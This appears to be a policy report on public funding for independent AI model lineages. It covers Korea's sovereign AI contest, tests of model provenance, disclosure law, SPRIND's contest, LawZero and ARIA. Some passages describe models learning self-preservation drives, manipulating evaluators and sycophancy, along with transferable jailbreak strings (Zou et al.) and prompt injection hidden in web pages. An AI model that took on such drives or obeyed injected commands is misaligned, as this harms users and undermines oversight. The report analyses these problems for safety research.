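Within a week, Naver faced a similar charge with better evidence. Its model HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think used a vision encoder, the component that turns pictures into numbers a language model can process. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 99.51% between the weights of this encoder and Qwen's. An encoder's weights are mostly in large layers whose numbers centre on zero, so unrelated encoders would score close to 0%. Naver confirmed the borrowing, and a representative called the encoder "a kind of tool" that the company could replace with its own (The Asia Business Daily, *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*).

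The ministry announced its decision on 15 January. LG led the first round with 90.2 points out of 100, against an average of 79.7. NC AI scored too low on the benchmarks to continue. Naver scored high enough to advance, but the ministry disqualified it because it had not trained the whole model from randomly initialised weights. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that a team starting from an existing open model should have tried to "completely reset the weights", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026).

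Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), a transcript of the ministry's briefing, shows that officials objected to Naver's encoder because Naver had kept the weights frozen, using them without further training, and not simply because the encoder was external. Naver had disclosed this in its technical report but had not asked the ministry beforehand whether it was acceptable. It later explained that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed one was a small part of the system, but by then the evaluation was over. The experts found that Upstage and SK Telecom had trained their own weights, and treated the complaints about their attribution as an ethical matter.

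The ministry was right that Naver's model was not entirely independent, though the shared part was limited. If a pattern in an image made Qwen's encoder misread a road sign, Naver's model would probably misread it too. But the part of Naver's model that reasoned and wrote answers had its own weights, so the two models could still have had different aims. Apertus 1.5, which also uses a Chinese model's software to read images, might well have failed the same test.

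Naver accepted the decision and did not reapply. In June 2026 it announced its own encoder and a small model for military use in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026). The disqualification may have encouraged this, although the company had said in January that it could switch to its own encoder.

### The later rounds

In February the ministry gave the empty place to Motif Technologies, a start-up it had rejected the previous summer, along with 768 B200 chips. Officials praised Motif's experience in designing its own architecture, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Technologies Selected in Additional Dokpamo Call*. The ministry also promised to define independence in more detail and to score teams by how much of the training they did themselves.

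The second round ended on 18 August with Motif's elimination, although Motif had the highest score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international index that combines many tests. Motif scored 47, Upstage 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31 (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). But the index counted for only 25 of the 100 points. The other 75 came from a Korean benchmark, ten outside experts and two panels of users. SK Telecom finished with 70.6 points, Upstage with 69.9, LG with 69.0 and Motif with 65.8 (이, 2026, *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*). Ryu said that Motif's technology was world-class but that its model had scored slightly lower on usability.

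The ministry had raised the points for independence and usability from 10 to 15 and asked the experts to check that every team met a minimum standard of independence, according to 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*. Independence still served mainly as a minimum requirement. Money Today (2026) credits Motif with developing its own architecture, tokenizer and optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training). A government that wanted models to fail in different ways might have kept Motif in the contest for those reasons, but the ministry was choosing models for Korean industry and had good reason to care about usability.

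The three remaining teams each got chips worth about 40 billion won for six months, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*. The ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027. By then it may have shifted most of its funding to other projects. Money Today (2026) reported in August that officials doubted the value of spreading chips among several teams and might concentrate them on one large model. In October the government announced a separate frontier project, to begin in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won, more than 20 times the original programme's budget. The project would spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the rest on data, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. Participating companies would have to match the public investment.

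Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon says the two programmes serve different needs, but Lee Seong-yeop, a professor at Korea University, doubts it. In Lee (2026), *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, the professor predicts that companies and public bodies would choose a successful frontier model over the existing programme's winners. South Korea could then end up using one strong model lineage after paying to start several weaker ones.

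### What "from scratch" can mean

Developers can borrow from each other in at least six ways, and each can carry different flaws.

| What a developer borrows | What may come with it | How an outsider could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| A whole model's weights | Almost any flaw in the parent | Compare the weights |
| One component, such as a vision encoder | Errors in reading images or sound | Compare that component's weights |
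| Architecture | Some tendency to make the same mistakes | Compare the designs |
| Tokenizer | Trouble with the same rare words or spellings | Compare the vocabularies |
| Training data | The same false beliefs, gaps or planted text | Inspect the data records |
| A teacher model's answers | The teacher's visible habits and some of its mistakes | Inspect the data records, since other tests are weak |

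The ministry's minimum condition covered only the weights. Solar Open met it, but Upstage trained the model partly on 4.5 trillion tokens of synthetic text. The models that wrote this text may have influenced Solar's behaviour far more than a borrowed encoder would have. A rule that rejects any frozen component but doesn't cover synthetic text can therefore rate the less independent of two models as the more independent one.

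Some Korean academics think the rule was too strict. Lee Kyung-jeon of Kyung Hee University argues in Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* that Korea need not insist on training from scratch if it has the legal right to modify and run a model on its own. This is a strong argument about sovereignty, because a ministry that holds a permanent licence and its own copy of Qwen's weights cannot lose access to them, although it would still depend on Alibaba for a successor. But the licence does not protect against a flaw hidden in the weights. New weights and different data matter more than ownership for preventing correlated failure.

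A government could score each row of the table separately instead of setting a single pass mark. It might reject a copied base model, deduct a little for a borrowed tokenizer, and make the deduction for teacher outputs depend on their number and which model produced them. The ministry's plan to score teams by their share of the training is a step towards this, but it measures a team's effort more than its model's independence, because a team could do all the training itself on text generated entirely by Qwen.

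### Testing whether two models share weights

Besides the LayerNorm problem, raw comparisons of weights, like those used against Upstage and Naver, can miss a copied model. Each large layer of a network contains thousands of hidden units, and their order doesn't affect the network's output. Someone who copies a model can shuffle the units, along with their connections, and get a model that behaves identically but whose weights look very different when compared one by one.

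Zhu and colleagues turn this property into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025). If two models, A and B, began from separate random weights, the order of A's units has nothing to do with the order of B's, so a shuffled copy of A should resemble B as much as the real A does. The test makes many shuffled copies of A, measures how closely each resembles B, and checks where the real A ranks. If the real A is closer to B than all of 999 shuffled copies, the probability of that happening by chance, called the p-value, is 1 in 1,000.

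The method makes no assumptions about training data, so training two models on the same web pages doesn't by itself make them look related. Zhu and colleagues tested it on all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models, and it correctly identified every pair that shared an origin, even when one model had been trained much further.

The false alarm rate depends on the threshold a regulator chooses. At a threshold of 1 in 100, about two of 210 unrelated pairs would be flagged by chance. A government that compared every bidder with every well-known base model would need a much stricter threshold, perhaps one in a million, before accusing anyone.

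Shuffling the copied units would defeat this version of the test, because their order would no longer match the original's, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second one. In most current language models, each unit in certain layers has two sets of incoming weights. The test matches the units in A to those in B using one set of weights, then again using the other. The two matchings agree if B is a copy of A, however the copier rearranged the units, and agree only by chance if the models are unrelated. This test also works when the two models have different architectures. Its p-values are not mathematically exact, but they behaved as they should in the experiments.

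Either test would have given the ministry better evidence about Solar Open than LayerNorm weights did. Each requires the weights of the two models being compared, which are easy to get for open-weight models but require the developer's cooperation for closed ones. Neither test can detect distillation, because a student model that starts from its own random weights is independent by these measures, even if a teacher model generated all its training text. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the tests should show that it was built from a Qwen model but not that it was trained on R1's outputs.

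### Testing from outputs alone

An agency that rents a closed model can see only its answers. During the second round, some people suspected that Korean teams had trained their models to do well on particular tests. When the ministry asked Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, Artificial Analysis found no evidence of systematic memorisation. Industry critics replied that a tester who sees only a model's answers can hardly establish what data or methods went into it (서, 2026, *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토*).

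Kuditipudi and colleagues make more progress in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025). A palimpsest is a manuscript on which newer writing covers older writing, and language models similarly tend to remember text from late in training better than text from early in training. If a developer shuffled its training documents randomly and recorded their order, it can check whether another model has the same pattern of memory. It gives the suspect model passages from the training data and measures the probability the model assigns to each one. If the model is unrelated, these probabilities should have no connection with the random order of the documents. A derivative should assign slightly higher probabilities to the later passages.

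Kuditipudi and colleagues tried this on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two model families whose training data are public. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong connection arising by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million. They also tested text without querying the model that produced it. One method looked for overlaps between the text and the training documents, and needed several hundred thousand tokens to work well. Another repeated the last part of the original model's training with the documents in different orders, then checked whether the text fitted the original model better than it fitted the retrained versions. This method needed only a few hundred tokens, but the tester must be able to retrain the model.

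These methods require data from the developer of the suspected parent model. To prove that a product descends from Qwen, an investigator would need Qwen's training documents and their order, which Alibaba has not published. Many companies also don't let customers see the probabilities their models assign to text, so the investigator has to estimate them.

Distillation remains the hardest case because the student learns from its teacher's answers, which probably contain only a faint trace of the order in which the teacher saw its own training data. Further training on other text would weaken that trace. The text-based test could be more useful on the student's training files than on its answers, because the files contain the teacher's actual words. But inspectors would have to obtain the files, and a developer could have paraphrased them.

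### Cursor's undisclosed base model

In March 2026, Cursor, an American company that makes a popular AI programming tool, released a coding model called Composer 2 without saying that it was built from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from China's Moonshot. A user soon found an internal model name that contained a reference to Kimi. Cursor then confirmed the origin, and one of its founders said it had been a mistake to leave Kimi out of the announcement. Moonshot said that Cursor had used the model legitimately, through a commercial partner.

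Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and that the rest was its own training. Composer 2 may therefore behave quite differently from Kimi. But a company that used both products to check each other's code would have wrongly thought they came from separate lineages. If Cursor had renamed the file, the company would have had little chance of finding out.

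### What the law requires developers to disclose

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document the architecture, training methods, data and computing power, and give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from that duty unless the model poses systemic risk. All developers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, must publish a summary of their training data. The Commission's template for the summary has fields for any earlier model the developer modified and any commercially available models that generated synthetic data for it. This comes close to what a diversity policy needs. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

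A company that modifies someone else's model legally counts as a developer only if the change is substantial. The Commission's guidelines set the usual threshold at one-third of the computing power used for the original model, and a company that meets it has to document only its own changes. Cursor says it used three times as much computing power as the Kimi base had required, which is well above the threshold. AI Singapore's Qwen-based model, with 0.3% added training text, is far below it.

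This threshold is poorly suited to protecting diversity because it exempts lightly modified models, which are the most likely to share their parent's flaws. The Commission sensibly wanted to spare thousands of small developers from documenting minor changes. But naming the parent model would take almost no work, so everyone who sells a derivative could be required to do it. The Act does require suppliers of high-risk systems to document how they used other companies' pre-trained models, but the EU has postponed those duties until at least December 2027.

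American rules are looser. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI, including those who substantially modify a model, to publish a summary of their training data. They must disclose whether they used synthetic data but don't have to name the model that produced it. In December 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to ask suppliers of language models for documentation such as model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits. A supplier could provide a thorough model card without naming the base model.

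### A minimum record, and the objection of trade secrecy

A purchasing agency or grant-maker could require a short record for every model it pays for. The record would list the base model and its exact version, any component whose weights came from elsewhere, the source of the architecture and tokenizer, and the main collections of training data. It would also list every teacher model, meaning any model that wrote training examples or rated answers, with the approximate share of the text each one supplied. Developers would update the record whenever they changed the base model or a teacher, because a product's origins can change without a change in its name.

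Developers that claim to have trained a base model from scratch should also keep the starting weights, the training log and several copies of the model saved during training. The log allows a quick check. A model with random weights predicts the next token no better than chance, so its first recorded error should be close to the natural logarithm of its vocabulary size, or about 12 for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. A model that starts from someone else's trained weights usually begins much lower. A developer could forge a log, but an inspector could pick two of the saved copies, repeat a short stretch of the training between them, and check whether the result matches. Korea's expert panel already examined the teams' logs.

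Companies will object that such a record would reveal trade secrets, and for some entries they would be right. The exact mixture of data can be a competitive advantage, and publishing it would encourage rivals to copy it, which would make their models more alike. The name of the base model is much less sensitive because it reveals little about what the developer did afterwards, and buyers need it to know whether two products can fail together. A government could therefore publish the names of parent and teacher models, and let an inspector see the data shares, logs and saved weights in confidence. For closed models, the inspector could run the independence test on the developer's computers and take away only the p-value.

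Some developers have a less respectable reason for secrecy, because they trained on a competitor's answers in breach of its terms of use. If they had to name their teacher models publicly, they could be sued, so they would be tempted to lie, and current tests would probably not catch them. The government could let them name such a model to the inspector alone. That would protect some developers from the consequences of breaking a contract, and the competitor would have good reason to complain. But the agency would at least know that the two models were related, and it needs to know that before it lets one check the other.

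The penalty for false records needs to be large enough to deter developers even when the chance of detection is small, such as repayment of the contract or grant and a ban on bidding for some years. Former employees could also provide evidence, as could the companies whose models served as teachers, since they may notice when thousands of accounts collect their models' answers.

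## Paying for different kinds of AI: Germany's contest for new frontier laboratories

Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation (SPRIND) is paying for new methods of developing AI, whereas South Korea's programme required new weights, which a team could produce with much the same methods as everyone else. Since July 2026, SPRIND has funded ten European teams to develop kinds of AI that differ from today's leading models, and its rules exclude copies of those models. The jury will not judge the teams' first results until February 2027, so it is too early to know whether any of the ideas work.

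### How the contest works

According to SPRIND's *The Vision* (2026), the contest is the agency's largest so far and should lead to at least three European frontier developers. It has a budget of €125 million, and SPRIND takes no shares in return. SPRIND divides the money across three stages, according to its presentation for applicants, *Next Frontier AI Challenge* (2026).

| Stage | Ends | Teams | Maximum per team | What a team should have by the end |
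|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2027 | 10 | €3 million | First technical evidence for its idea |
| 2 | October 2027 | 6 | €8 million | Proof that the idea does or doesn't scale, and a 5–10-fold gain on a relevant measure |
| 3 | July 2028 | 3 | €15.5 million | A working prototype that users are testing |

The maximum payments add up to €124.5 million. After each stage, the jury can tell a team to continue, change direction or stop.

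Applicants had to propose an approach that promised at least a tenfold improvement in one important measure, such as the data or energy a system needs or its ability to keep learning. SPRIND ruled out rebuilding or adapting established models such as Llama and Qwen, small improvements to the standard design, and plans that relied mainly on more computing power. This is stricter than South Korea's rule because it excludes teams that train a standard model from random weights. But the presentation doesn't mention training on other models' answers, which can also make a new system resemble old ones.

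Teams from more than 30 countries applied. Of the ten winners, three are from Germany, two each from Britain, France and Switzerland, and one from Italy, according to SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026). Two have not revealed their names. The projects include AI for robots, systems that learn continuously from each interaction, and work on live sensor data, industrial design and automated science. One project trains a model on the weights of other neural networks to make language models more efficient. This unusual method may add little independence, since the system would learn from the models it is meant to differ from.

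The prize money cannot pay for a frontier model. A team that spent its whole first payment on computing at $2.50 per GPU-hour would get about 1.4 million GPU-hours, less than a quarter of what the main training run for Apertus used. A winner's full €26.5 million would pay for about two such runs. SPRIND therefore plans to help each winner raise up to €1 billion afterwards. That money is not in the contest's budget and would have to come from outside investors, according to The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition*.

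This dependence affects which ideas survive. The jury scores the approach, the work plan, the team and the economics, including the potential to attract further funding. None of these criteria covers whether a system would fail differently from existing ones. A team with a safer but less profitable idea could lose its place to a team that investors might have funded anyway.

The teams keep the rights to their work. If a team doesn't put its results to commercial use, SPRIND can require it to license them to others on fair terms. SPRIND keeps this right for three years after the team's contract ends. Another developer could then take up an idea that investors had overlooked. But SPRIND owns no shares, so it has no shareholder vote if a larger developer wants to buy a winner and close its project.

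### What the leading models have in common

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, then updates each list many times by mixing in information from the other tokens it has read, with more weight on the relevant ones. In the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model's weights to reduce

loss = −log P(next token | earlier tokens)

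The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next, so the model learns to continue text as its writers would have. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model tries many answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that both stages of training can cause misalignment. A model that learns to imitate people's writing may also learn to imitate their drives, such as self-preservation. A model rewarded for pleasing evaluators may learn to influence them instead of informing them. Sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, is a mild and well-documented case. If this account is right, two developers could separately produce models with similar bad aims, even without sharing weights.

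Another weakness is that these models process instructions and data as a single stream of tokens. An agent asked to summarise a web page may therefore follow a command hidden in the page. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used an automated search to find strings of characters that made Vicuna, an open model, answer harmful requests. The same strings worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 up to 88% of the time, but on Anthropic's Claude 2 only about 2% of the time. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which may explain much of the difference. The shared recipe probably makes such attacks easier to transfer, but training one model on another's output seems to matter too.

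### A predictor with no aims of its own

LawZero, a Canadian non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, is trying to remove the causes that Bengio and colleagues identify. Its "Scientist AI" would estimate the probability that a statement is true without choosing answers for their effect.

The system first changes how it records its training text. If a forum post claims that a vaccine causes an illness, the system records that a certain person made the claim in a certain place on a certain date, rather than storing the claim as a fact or as a sentence to imitate. Only direct measurements, completed calculations and proven statements count as facts. The system can then treat a threat or a plea for survival as evidence about the person who wrote it.

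A neural network called the Predictor learns to answer questions from these records. For a statement y and background information x, it should approximate

Q(y | x) ≈ P(y | x, data)

where P is the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign, given its starting assumptions and the data. For harder questions, a second component proposes intermediate statements, much as a scientist might sketch a proof, and the Predictor judges each of them.

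LawZero also wants to keep the consequences of the Predictor's answers out of its training. If a bank uses a model to forecast bank runs and the developer rewards forecasts that come true, the model could learn to make alarming forecasts, which frighten customers into withdrawing their money and so cause a run. The Predictor would learn only from a fixed set of data, so training would never reward it for making a prediction come true.

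Finally, ordinary software decides whether to release an answer or permit an action. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the consequences, and the software compares them with safety limits set in advance. In the version by Bengio and colleagues, the software compares the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), with and without the answer. If answering would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds would rise by about 2.3, and a system with a limit of 2 would withhold the answer.

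Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that few possible Predictors do this and that nothing in training favours them. The proof depends on its assumptions, which nobody has tested on a powerful system. The step that turns raw text into records has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm yet. The argument also doesn't cover harm from ordinary mistakes or from people who misuse accurate predictions.

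Scientist AI may also be less separate from existing models than its design suggests. Bengio told the Guardian in 2025 that LawZero would start from open-source models. A Predictor built from Qwen's weights would be a new kind of AI but would still descend from Qwen, and it might keep some of the behaviors that LawZero wants to avoid.

LawZero launched with US$30 million from donors and had raised more than US$35 million by August 2025, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). In July 2026, it accepted donated computing resources from Nvidia (LawZero, 2026), so it shares a hardware supplier with many of the developers it hopes to check. In September, Canada and Germany promised it up to C$300 million (LawZero, 2026). If they pay in full, LawZero will get more than SPRIND is giving all ten of its teams. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives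 $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (BetaKit, 2026) reports that the money will help pay for an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada. LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from government pressure, but resisting that pressure will be harder now that governments are likely to be its main funders.

### World models

A world model predicts what will happen next in an environment, often from video instead of text. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that predicting text will not give a machine a good understanding of the physical world. His company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build world models.

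LeCun's preferred design does not try to predict every pixel. An encoder turns a video frame into a list of numbers that describes it, and a predictor estimates the list for a later frame, given the action a robot takes in between. Training reduces

error = ‖predictor(encoder(now), action) − encoder(later)‖²

The encoder could bring the error to zero without learning anything useful by giving every frame the same list. Designers prevent this in various ways, such as comparing the prediction with the output of a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

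Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025 while LeCun was still at the company, was trained on more than a million hours of video and then 62 hours of robot recordings. To move an object, it predicted the results of many action sequences, chose the one that ended closest to a picture of the goal, took the first step and planned again. It picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new settings 65% to 80% of the time.

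A world model trained this way avoids the problems of imitating text, such as learning to argue for its own survival as a person would. Its developers also state its goal explicitly, which lets them inspect it. But the system still acts to bring about an outcome, which is the danger that worries LawZero most, and the goal may be badly chosen. If the target is a picture of a clear table, the system may match it by sweeping the plates onto the floor.

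### Answers that come with proofs

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has taken another approach since 2024 with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme for which Bengio became scientific director. It aims to let people use a powerful AI without having to trust it. The AI proposes a solution with a mathematical proof that the solution meets a safety requirement, and a much simpler program checks the proof.

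This requires a mathematical model of the situation, a precise statement of what must not happen, and a proof that the solution prevents it. Suppose an AI designs a controller to stop a train before a red signal. The train has speed v and is d metres from the signal, and its brakes slow it by a metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is v² / (2a), so define

B = v² / (2a) − d

The train can stop in time as long as B is no greater than zero. The controller applies full brakes as soon as B reaches zero. From then on, the stopping distance and the remaining distance shrink at the same rate, so B stays at zero until the train stops at the signal. The checker only has to confirm this calculation, and needs no information about how the AI designed the controller or what other goals the AI might have.

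However, the proof applies to the model and not directly to the train. At 30 metres per second with a = 1, the stopping distance is 450 metres. If wet rails reduce a to 0.8, the train needs about 562 metres and passes the signal by 112 metres, although the proof contains no error. An engineer could allow for wet rails by proving the result for every value of a down to 0.7. Doing the same for a customer service agent is much harder, because nobody has a mathematical model of everything a customer might do or an exact definition of treating a customer badly.

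Proofs could therefore prevent some correlated failures but create a new kind. Three unrelated AI models could all be misaligned and still be unable to get an unsafe controller past the checker. But if every railway used the same mathematical model, with the same mistake about wet rails, using a variety of AI systems would not help.

### Would a different architecture fail differently?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues gave a reason for doubt in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), arguing that neural networks come to represent the world in the same way as they improve. Their explanation was that all networks learn from the same reality, and that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. To test the hypothesis, they took a set of items, listed each item's ten nearest neighbours according to one network, and counted how many were also among its ten nearest according to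 another. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones agreed more. Better language models also agreed more with vision models about which pictures and captions belonged together, even though the language models had learned from text and the vision models from images.

Agreement between language and vision models was still low, at about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means identical neighbours. With roughly 1,000 items, chance alone would give about 0.01, so the similarity was real, but about five out of six neighbours differed. Huh and colleagues left open whether the score reflected weak agreement or strong agreement hidden by noise.

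Later researchers disagreed about how much convergence there is. In 2025 Jha and colleagues trained a program to translate between the representations of different text models without showing it the same text in both, which would be hard if the models had little in common. But nearly all of those models were transformers. In 2026 Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that similarity scores can rise just because networks are larger. After they corrected for this, the overall layout of the networks' representations no longer seemed to be converging, though different networks still placed the same items close together. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that agreement between vision and language models fell sharply when researchers compared millions of items instead of about a thousand. The two 2026 papers weaken the original claim but don't show that different networks are unrelated.

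Even complete convergence would not settle the safety question, because two systems can treat the same things as alike and still have different aims. Studies of mistakes are more directly relevant. Kim and colleagues found that architecture had a modest effect among language models. But in 2020, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann tested an image model with feedback loops inspired by the primate brain and found that it behaved almost like an ordinary network.

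In 2021, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk compared image classifiers of similar accuracy that differed in their settings, architecture, training objective or data. Two models shared fewer mistakes when their training differed more, and changing the objective or the data had a larger effect than changing the architecture. Two models that were each about 76.5% accurate reached 83.4% when combined, because they were good at different kinds of images.

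This result is encouraging for the funded alternatives, which mostly change the training objective and data rather than the network design. V-JEPA 2 uses a transformer, and Scientist AI could too. A government that wants models to fail in different ways should therefore give more weight to their training objectives and data than to new network designs. But the evidence comes from small image models, and nobody has shown that these changes would give highly capable systems different aims.

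### If the alternative is weak, or too strong

An alternative far behind the frontier, such as Apertus, may be too weak to check the leading models. It could be set to block any action it can't classify with confidence, but a company whose agents propose 10,000 actions a day would soon turn off a monitor that stopped 2,000 of them. A world model for robots also can't replace a language model that answers letters for a tax office.

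Proof checkers avoid much of this problem because checking a proof requires far less ability than finding one. A small, old program can check a proof by the most capable model, if people have written the right safety requirement. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues also found that a much less accurate model could improve a better one's results if it had learned differently. An alternative used for monitoring therefore mainly has to be good at what the leading system gets wrong.

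Success would bring another danger. SPRIND asked for tenfold improvements, and a method that needs a tenth of the computing power would let many more people train dangerous models. Such models could also fall below legal thresholds. A model that now takes 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train would need 5 × 10²⁴, which is below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, although the European Commission could still designate it as posing such a risk. ARIA's separate £42 million programme, Scaling Compute, raises the same concern because it aims to cut the cost of AI computing a thousandfold.

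Bengio and colleagues accept that people could build an agent even from Scientist AI's Predictor. If its predictions were accurate, a user could ask which of 1,000 plans is most likely to succeed, carry out that plan and repeat the process. LawZero's safeguards would have to stay attached to the Predictor to work, and a thief who copied the weights could leave them out.

A successful method may also stop being an alternative once competitors copy it. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and within a few years nearly every leading developer had adopted it. If one of SPRIND's teams found something ten times better, its competitors would try to adopt that too, and the world could end up dependent on the new method instead of the old one. SPRIND expects teams to develop technical secrets and private data, which might delay copying but would also make it harder for outsiders to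 find flaws. Lasting diversity would require someone to keep paying for the older method after it stopped being the best.

### Why governments might pay

The usual case for public funding is that private investors put most of their money into the method that already works. A research idea can also win because it suits the chips and software of its day, which the computer scientist Sara Hooker has called the "hardware lottery". Transformers run very well on Nvidia's chips, and a method that does not will look worse in early tests even if it has more potential. The Brussels think tank CFG argues that a public-private non-profit has less pressure to release products quickly and can try methods that profit-seeking developers have less incentive to explore.

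Seven European countries and the European Commission have adopted a similar plan. In December 2026, they launched the European Future AI Initiative, which will combine public computing power with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) describes it as a non-profit and reports private commitments of €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of more than €1 billion, with work expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

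A larger laboratory will not necessarily choose unusual methods. In February, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) described plans for a European non-profit laboratory, probably the forerunner of this one. Its early priorities included world models, but also reinforcement learning and AI agents, which the leading developers already pursue. Germany is now supporting a contest, a shared laboratory and LawZero, so its money is at least spread among different ways of choosing research.

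The claim that investors ignore alternatives has become weaker. SPRIND itself cites recent billion-dollar investments in AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Recursive Superintelligence, and one investment of that size is about seven times the contest's budget. SPRIND's Johannes Otterbach replies that Europe needs thirty such companies, not three. Tech.eu's *AI* (2026) reports that large deals dominated European AI investment in the first half of the year, so a lesser-known team with an unusual idea may still struggle to raise money.

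Investors are also backing alternatives for their commercial promise, which may have little to do with safety. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by former Google DeepMind researcher David Silver, aims to build AI that learns from its own experience through reinforcement learning. This would avoid copying human text, but it relies even more on the kind of training that Bengio and colleagues blame for unintended aims. Recursive Superintelligence aims to build AI that improves itself. Both companies could add variety while increasing the overall risk.

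Public money is easier to justify for work whose benefits go mostly to people who don't pay for it. A trustworthy monitor or a proof checker would protect everyone affected by an AI system, but the tool's developer could charge only the system's owner. This justification applies better to LawZero and Safeguarded AI than to a contest whose winners must attract large investors.

SPRIND could narrow the gap before it eliminates its first four teams in February. It could give the prototypes and some leading models the same tasks wherever their abilities overlap, compare their mistakes, and give extra credit to teams whose systems fail on different tasks. This would cost little compared with the €48 million it plans to spend in the second stage. Because it pays in stages, SPRIND could also tie later payments to how safely each team handles what it has built.

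## Safety and security conditions on public money: the US chip subsidies as a precedent

Each frontier developer that a government helps create may add a model lineage, but it is also another place from which someone could steal or release a dangerous model. Governments can limit that risk by attaching safety and security conditions to their money. The United States has attached conditions to its subsidies for chip factories. Its dealings with Intel, which won the largest grant, show which conditions last when a recipient gets into trouble.

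Suppose four developers each have a 5% chance per year of having their best model stolen. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Three newcomers, the number SPRIND hopes to create, might have weaker security. If each had a 10% chance of a theft, the total would rise to 41%. If conditions on their funding cut that chance to 1% each, the total would be 21%. These probabilities are invented, and the calculation treats every model as equally dangerous to lose, although a newcomer's early models would be less dangerous.

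### What the chip subsidies required

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to build and modernise American chip factories. Congress did not want companies to take the money and then expand in China, so recipients had to promise not to significantly increase their chip-making capacity in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years. They also had to avoid joint research and licensing deals involving sensitive technologies with certain foreign organisations.

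The CHIPS Program Office's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) turned these promises into detailed rules. An expansion counts if new physical space raises a factory's capacity by more than 5%. The rules make exceptions for older kinds of chip, but a new factory qualifies only if at least 85% of its output, by value, ends up in products used in the country where it stands. The office kept the 5% limit despite companies' complaints that it would in practice freeze their existing factories for a decade.

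A company that plans an expansion must notify the Commerce Department, and its chief executive must certify the details. The department has 90 days to reach an initial decision. It can also open a review on its own initiative or after an outside tip. If the department finds a violation, the company must abandon the project or repay the whole subsidy. The department may waive repayment if the company accepts and keeps to an agreement that reduces the risk to national security.

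The limit was easier to enforce because it measured added physical space, such as cleanrooms (the dust-free halls in which chips are made). New space is hard to hide and doesn't vary from month to month as a factory's output does. The office had first proposed a definition that could also have counted new equipment, but settled on physical space after companies replied that they upgrade machines all the time.

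The final definition referred to expanding "an existing facility", which seemed to let a company build an entirely new factory in China. The CHIPS Program Office corrected this in December 2023. It had already addressed another gap, which would have let a parent company take the subsidy through one subsidiary and do the forbidden research through another. Funding agreements can therefore require a recipient to repay money because of what its related companies do. An AI grant would need a similar term, or a developer could train its funded model in one company and a more dangerous successor in another.

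### How Intel's terms changed

Intel signed its funding agreement in November 2024. The government would pay up to $7.865 billion as the company reached milestones in its building projects, and would receive a share of any unusually high cash flow from them. By August 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion, according to ETCentric's *U.S. Is Taking 10 Percent Intel Stake in Equity for Grants Deal* (2025). It had also lost $2.9 billion in a single quarter, which cast doubt on whether it could meet the terms for receiving the rest of the money.

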